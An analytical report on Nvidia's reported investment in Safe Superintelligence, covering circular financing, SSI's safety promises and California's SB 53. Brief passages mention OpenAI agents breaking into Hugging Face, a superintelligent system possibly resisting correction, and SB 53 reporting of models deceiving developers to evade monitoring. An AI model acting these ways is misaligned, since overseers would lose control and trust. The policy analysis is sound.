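As far as anyone knows, the SSI deal has only the equity half of what the Fed described. Nvidia can't lose more on the shares than it paid for them, and the money it has paid is already on its balance sheet. Nvidia would have the hidden exposure that worried the Fed only if it had also guaranteed SSI's rent or the debts of whichever company buys SSI's computers, and there is no report that it has.

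### Telecom loans around 2000

Critics often compare Nvidia's deals with the loans that telephone equipment makers gave their customers during the internet boom. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that provided wireless connections to office buildings. Winstar used much of the money to buy equipment from Lucent, which recorded the sales as revenue.

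Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and other new telephone companies failed at about the same time. These failures left the manufacturers with both bad loans and fewer customers, the double exposure that Kisner described. Equipment from the failed companies also came onto the second-hand market, where it competed with new products.

The comparison fits the AI industry in some respects. According to 樊, the Fed expects that investment in data centers may soon grow faster than telecom investment did in the 1990s. It also noted that until this year the large cloud companies had paid for much of their construction from strong cash flow, which limited their borrowing. Many telephone companies in 2000 did not have such strong cash flow.

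The comparison fails for SSI mainly because Nvidia bought shares. Winstar had to make payments on its loans whether or not its business succeeded. SSI has nothing to repay, so it can spend years on research without defaulting on Nvidia's investment, and a failed experiment would not by itself bankrupt it.

If SSI fails, Nvidia would be worse off holding shares than if it had made a loan, because a bankrupt company's lenders are repaid before its shareholders. But Nvidia would share in any success, while Lucent could have earned little beyond interest and its profit on the equipment. Lucent needed Winstar to become a stable telephone company, whereas investing in SSI could make sense for Nvidia even if it thought failure likely, provided that success would be worth enough.

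The second-hand market might also work differently, because GPUs lose value much faster than fiber-optic cable as newer ones arrive. Cable from 2000 stayed useful for many years, and cheap capacity later helped internet companies grow. If SSI failed in 2029, its Vera Rubin systems would compete less with Nvidia's newest chips than Winstar's equipment did with Lucent's, but they would also be worth less to lenders who held them as collateral.

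Nvidia's guarantees are more like the telecom loans than its stake in SSI is. When Nvidia guarantees a customer's lease, it must cover a default but doesn't share in the customer's success unless it also owns stock.

### Huang's defense and Kress's doubts

Huang has defended Nvidia's investments mainly by pointing to the chip business and ownership stakes Nvidia gets from them. In November 2025 he said that Anthropic would use Nvidia's chips for the first time as a result of their deal, and that Nvidia would own part of a company he expected to be very successful. "We run them all," he said of the leading AI developers, as Goldman reported.

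This is a fair business reason, but it doesn't answer the objection. If Anthropic bought Nvidia's chips because of the investment, then Nvidia did use its own money to create some of its sales. Huang's answer makes more sense as a claim that the sales and the shares together are worth the price.

He kept to that position on 26 August 2026, telling CNBC that the risk was low. But according to Dina, Huang and Kress had by then begun to question the returns on some of Nvidia's financing deals, and by the end of the month Nvidia had paused several that were in progress. It also reduced its planned support for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The SSI deal came just before this change, in the same month that Nvidia announced a broader financing program.

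Kress seems to have had doubts for longer. Estrada cites reports that in the spring of 2026 she questioned how Nvidia chose the startups whose loans it backed and how it valued the guarantees. Reuters' *Colette Kress, The CFO Who Challenged Huang's Bets, is Nvidia's Interim CEO* (2026) describes her as an important counterweight to Huang, citing two sources. None of these accounts gives her view of the SSI investment.

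Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, and Kress took over as interim chief executive. Five days later she told analysts that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" and would be "disciplined and selective." She said Nvidia was still willing to help finance some customers' data centers after looking closely at each company's strength and plans.

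She described the review as being about future deals, so it gives no reason to think that Nvidia would try to get out of its agreement with SSI. The review matters more for a second investment, because a lab with no sales would have trouble showing financial strength, though Nvidia could judge a purchase of shares differently from a loan guarantee.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Kress went back to being only finance chief. She spoke publicly again on 1 December, at a conference held by the bank UBS. *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress speaks up about recent leadership tumult* (Estrada, 2026) reports that she answered questions about an investigation of Nvidia's accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Kress said Nvidia would give the SEC any information it asked for.

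The exact scope of that investigation is unclear, and neither Nvidia nor the SEC has linked it to SSI. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. But Nvidia delayed its detailed quarterly report because, Kress said, it had to "work through a little bit more of our risks." She expected Nvidia to publish it by the 4 December deadline. The day before she spoke, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer, a post it didn't have.

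Since his return, Huang does not appear to have said publicly whether he will keep to Kress's stricter approach. Dina's account suggests he had already moved toward it before he resigned, so he seems unlikely to go back to the freer spending of early 2026.

### How far the objection applies to SSI

SSI is close to a pure case of circular financing. When OpenAI or Anthropic buys computing, some of the money comes from people who pay to use its models, so the purchase is at least partly a sign that customers want AI. A purchase by SSI is evidence only that investors believe in Sutskever, and if Nvidia's money pays for it, the main investor is also the company selling the chips.

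SSI may still make good use of the computers. A research lab has to buy equipment before it has results, and drug companies spend investors' money this way for years. SSI also needs a larger computer to test its method at scale, whoever sells it. The objection is a good reason not to count the resulting sales as evidence of demand for AI, but a poor argument that SSI should have refused the money.

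It also does not show that the deal endangers Nvidia or the financial system. The reported sum is about three weeks of Nvidia's free cash flow if the July quarter's $21.3 billion is typical, and SSI is not known to owe money to any lender. The undisclosed terms could change this assessment somewhat. If Nvidia guaranteed SSI's rent, for example, it would take on a liability that could outlast the $5 billion.

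SSI's lack of revenue matters most after it has spent the money. A company with customers can use its revenue to replace its computers. If SSI spends Nvidia's investment in two years and still has nothing to sell, it will stop ordering from Nvidia unless somebody invests again. Nvidia would then have to either lose a customer or fund SSI's purchases again.

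## SSI's safety promises and what outsiders can check

SSI's founding statement of June 2024 fits on one screen, and the lab has added very little to it since. SSI promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead." It also said its business model would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures."

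These are statements of intent, and nothing public binds SSI to them. Its website describes no charter, trust or independent board with the power to stop the founders. Even that power can have little effect, as Sutskever saw at OpenAI when Altman returned within days of the board removing him. Unless SSI has safeguards it hasn't disclosed, outsiders are relying on the judgment of Sutskever and Levy.

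### What it would mean for safety to stay ahead

SSI has not explained how it would tell whether safety was ahead of capabilities. One workable reading is that the lab must have safeguards strong enough to contain a dangerous ability before a model gains it. To follow that rule, SSI would need a list of dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, tests that show when a model is close to one, and a commitment to stop training if the safeguards aren't ready.

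Other labs publish such rules, usually called safety frameworks. The major developers had already made them an industry best practice by 2025, according to the legislature's findings in AGORA's text of a California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

In SSI's promise, speed and safety conflict only when capabilities catch up with the safeguards. SSI would then have to slow down, and nobody outside could tell whether it had. The new computer could make that happen sooner, because larger training runs can produce abilities that smaller ones didn't. SSI could also use the computer for safety research, but it hasn't published how much compute it sets aside for that, whereas Leike could point to a promised 20% at OpenAI. Such a share is hard to define at SSI because the founders wrote that they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem."

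### The straight shot and Sutskever's "Maybe"

The straight shot is meant to protect safety by keeping SSI out of the market. Sutskever told Patel that companies that sell AI have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs. For example, a company may cut its safety tests short if a rival is about to release a better model. SSI planned to avoid this pressure by releasing something only when it was ready.

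When Patel asked in November 2025 whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered, "Maybe." He said SSI might change it if superintelligence turned out to be far off, or because it is valuable for people to see the most powerful AI at work. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do can't compare with watching an AI do it.

Patel also objected that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He couldn't think of another field where engineers had made a product safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever replied that he would release the system gradually even under a straight shot, and that the only question was what came out first. Later in the interview, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance," and that this might change SSI's plans.

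Patel's comparison works well for ordinary faults but less well for a superintelligence. After a crash, engineers can ground the other aircraft and repair them, but a superintelligent system might resist correction. Gradual release helps only if early versions are weak enough to correct and similar enough to later ones to reveal the faults those will have. It helps less if the system keeps learning after release, because a weak early version could become a strong one while customers are using it.

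Sutskever softened SSI's plan in an interview eight months before Nvidia's investment. FutureSearch misdates that interview to July 2026, which can make the two events seem simultaneous. The plan hasn't officially changed, and in its joint release with Nvidia, SSI still described itself as a "straight-shot" lab with one product.

Sutskever's reasons for changing the plan may have weakened since the interview. Other companies have already shown the public what powerful AI can do, sometimes unintentionally, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. And if the leading labs are right that AGI is only a few years away, SSI won't have to survive a long wait.

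Sutskever's own assumptions still give SSI good reason to release something before it reaches superintelligence. He estimates that superintelligence is 5 to 20 years away, which is a long time to depend on investors' money. If SSI's system also learns in a new way, SSI may learn little about how it will fail from the failures of other companies' models.

### Whether Nvidia's money protects the plan

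The deal arguably fits SSI's promises because SSI doesn't have to repay Nvidia or find customers by a known date. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the lab was focusing on research and the answer "will reveal itself," which few lenders would accept from a borrower.

Nvidia may also be more patient than SSI's other investors. Semafor argued that Nvidia is betting mainly that somebody will need the computers. If so, it has less reason to push for an early release than a venture capital firm, whose return depends entirely on SSI's shares.

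SSI has also resisted commercial pressure once, when it turned down Meta. Sutskever told Patel that Gross "in some sense said yes" to Meta and gained "near-term liquidity," meaning wealth he could soon turn into cash. Sutskever said nobody else from SSI joined Meta.

Simple arithmetic counts against the idea that the deal buys time. The reported $5 billion raised SSI's total funding from $3 billion to $8 billion, or 2.7 times, while SSI plans to increase its compute tenfold. If its costs rise as fast as its compute, the money will last only about a quarter as long. More generally, the deal lets SSI go longer without new funding only if

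new yearly costs / old yearly costs < (cash left before the deal + $5 billion) / cash left before the deal

If SSI still had its whole $3 billion, the deal would extend the time it can operate without new money only if its costs rose less than 2.7-fold. If it had already spent half, the limit would be 4.3-fold. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so a tenfold increase in compute may not cost ten times as much, but it would have to cost much less than that for the deal to give SSI more time. More likely, Nvidia has paid for a bigger experiment, and SSI will need new money within a few years. The next investors will probably want to see results.

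SSI promised only to avoid "short-term" pressure, so a demand for results in 2028 might not break the wording of that promise. But it would still make SSI more tempted to build a product.

SSI's founding statement describes its investors as "aligned" with its goal, but Nvidia, unlike the founding investors, earns more when labs use more compute, whether or not their work is safe. If SSI paused a large training run because its safeguards weren't ready, it might also delay its next chip order. Nobody has reported that Nvidia would object to such a pause, or that it has voting or veto rights to stop it.

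The only report that investors were pushing for a product comes from Globes, and it is unconfirmed. Globes wrote in August 2026 that "it is estimated" that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a launch. It named no source and listed SSI's backers, including Nvidia, Alphabet, Sequoia and Greenoaks, without making clear which of them were pressing him. The same article predicted a launch that never came. Such pressure is plausible after two years without a product, but the report adds little evidence of it.

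### Another competitor in the race

Another objection is that Nvidia has funded one more competitor, whether or not SSI stays independent. People who leave an AI lab over safety and start their own can speed up the race they were worried about, because more labs pursuing superintelligence put more pressure on each to hurry. SSI itself promised to go "as fast as possible."

For now, SSI is probably too small to make rival labs move much faster, since OpenAI will still have dozens of times as much compute after SSI's increase. SSI would affect them far more if its method worked. Rivals would then try to find the method too, as Sutskever expects, so a breakthrough by SSI could speed up every lab, including those that care less about safety.

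SSI's side argues that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better to have a careful lab among the leaders. Sutskever described SSI as an attempt "to be a voice and a participant." He also expects companies to become much more cautious once AI feels powerful to them, and he expects fierce rivals to cooperate on safety.

Sutskever also expects the companies' alignment strategies to converge, which weakens this answer. When Patel asked what set SSI apart, he named its technical approach. If every lab ends up with much the same safety strategy, the world gains less from having one more lab. To add more than that, SSI would have to be more careful than its rivals before the strategies converge, or find a safety method they would miss, and it has published no evidence of either.

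### What Nvidia has seen and the public has not

Outsiders have no model or paper to examine, and SSI's website has no safety framework or outside evaluation of its work. In December 2025, the lab's news page, *Updates* (2025), had only two entries, both company news.

Neither the website nor the joint release mentions any work with a government testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, though SSI could still be working with one in confidence.

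One reasonable safety argument for keeping the research secret is that it could slow down rivals who would start looking for a better way of learning as soon as they knew one existed. That justifies withholding the method and perhaps SSI's results, but not a safety framework. SSI could publish which abilities it tests for and when it would stop without revealing how its models learn.

Nvidia's "rare access" also weakens the argument that secrecy rules out outside evaluation. SSI showed Nvidia its closely guarded research when it needed a partner, so it could presumably show a safety evaluator the same research under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing it with an evaluator would be less risky in one respect, because Nvidia trains its own AI models and supplies SSI's competitors.

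Nvidia's review is not a substitute for a safety evaluation. An investor that sells computers needs to know whether a method is promising and how much hardware it will use, much more than whether the resulting system would deceive its makers. The release describes SSI's intended AI as "robustly aligned," but neither company has said that Nvidia examined this.

Outsiders may have to wait a long time for better evidence. FutureSearch expects SSI to catch up with the best models in 2031 without showing the public anything before then, so people would learn of its success from leaks and expert assessments. The law could force SSI to disclose more in the meantime, but it currently requires very little of a lab like SSI.

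### When California's AI law would cover SSI

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most relevant law for SSI, which has its main US office in Palo Alto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 can apply to a company before it releases anything. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a general-purpose model that uses, or is meant to use, more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. SSI's planned computer could probably perform that many operations within weeks, so SSI could come under the law soon after the computer arrives. Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has already started a training run that large.

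SSI's models might also stay below the limit for good, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did, because SSI is pursuing a more efficient way for models to learn. If this works, SSI could build an extremely capable system without ever becoming a frontier developer. A model that keeps learning after release might exceed the limit later, but it isn't clear whether learning from customers' documents would count as a change made by the developer.

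The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SSI has no revenue, and even if it started selling in 2027 and earned $1 billion that year, it would not count as large until 2028.

Nvidia's revenue would count toward SSI's only if Nvidia controlled SSI, because the law defines affiliates by control. A stake of 5% to 15% would not normally give Nvidia control. If the undisclosed terms gave it control, SSI would count as a large developer from the day it started a big enough training run.

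The table shows what SB 53 would require of SSI if it started such a run while it had no revenue.

| Duty | Which frontier developers | Would SSI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | All | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All | Yes |
| Protect safety employees who report dangers | All | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All, when they release a model | Only on release |
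| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large | No |
| Give safety employees an anonymous reporting channel | Large | No |

Incident reporting matters most for a lab that doesn't release its models. SSI would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This requirement excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

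The public would learn little even then. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous yearly summaries.

SSI would also risk little by ignoring the rule. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million per violation, but the law's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. SSI could fail to report an incident, or mislead the public about catastrophic risk, without facing that penalty.

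SSI employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents could still sue the company if it retaliated against them for reporting a danger. At a lab with a few dozen staff, that may be only a handful of people, though California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations.

The legislature used a revenue test to spare small companies that are behind the frontier. That test misses SSI, which has raised around $8 billion but still counts as small. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. A test based on money raised or spent on compute would cover SSI, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

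### Europe, New York and a possible federal law

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. SSI has released nothing, so the Act places no duties on its current work, however large its training runs are.

If SSI released a model in Europe, it would face stricter requirements under the Act than under California's law. The strictest rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, regardless of the company's revenue. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with no sales could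 still be fined up to €15 million.

One of these duties can begin before release. A company that plans to offer a model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the limit. SSI could delay this notice as long as it has no plans to offer a model there.

Other American states have largely followed California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that more modest bills close to existing company practice had become law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its main duties also fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315. It was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared these laws with a draft federal one, the Great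 American AI Act.

The federal draft closely tracks the state laws but would override many of them. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress kept California's revenue test, little would change for SSI, which would still avoid the heaviest duties until it had a product to sell.
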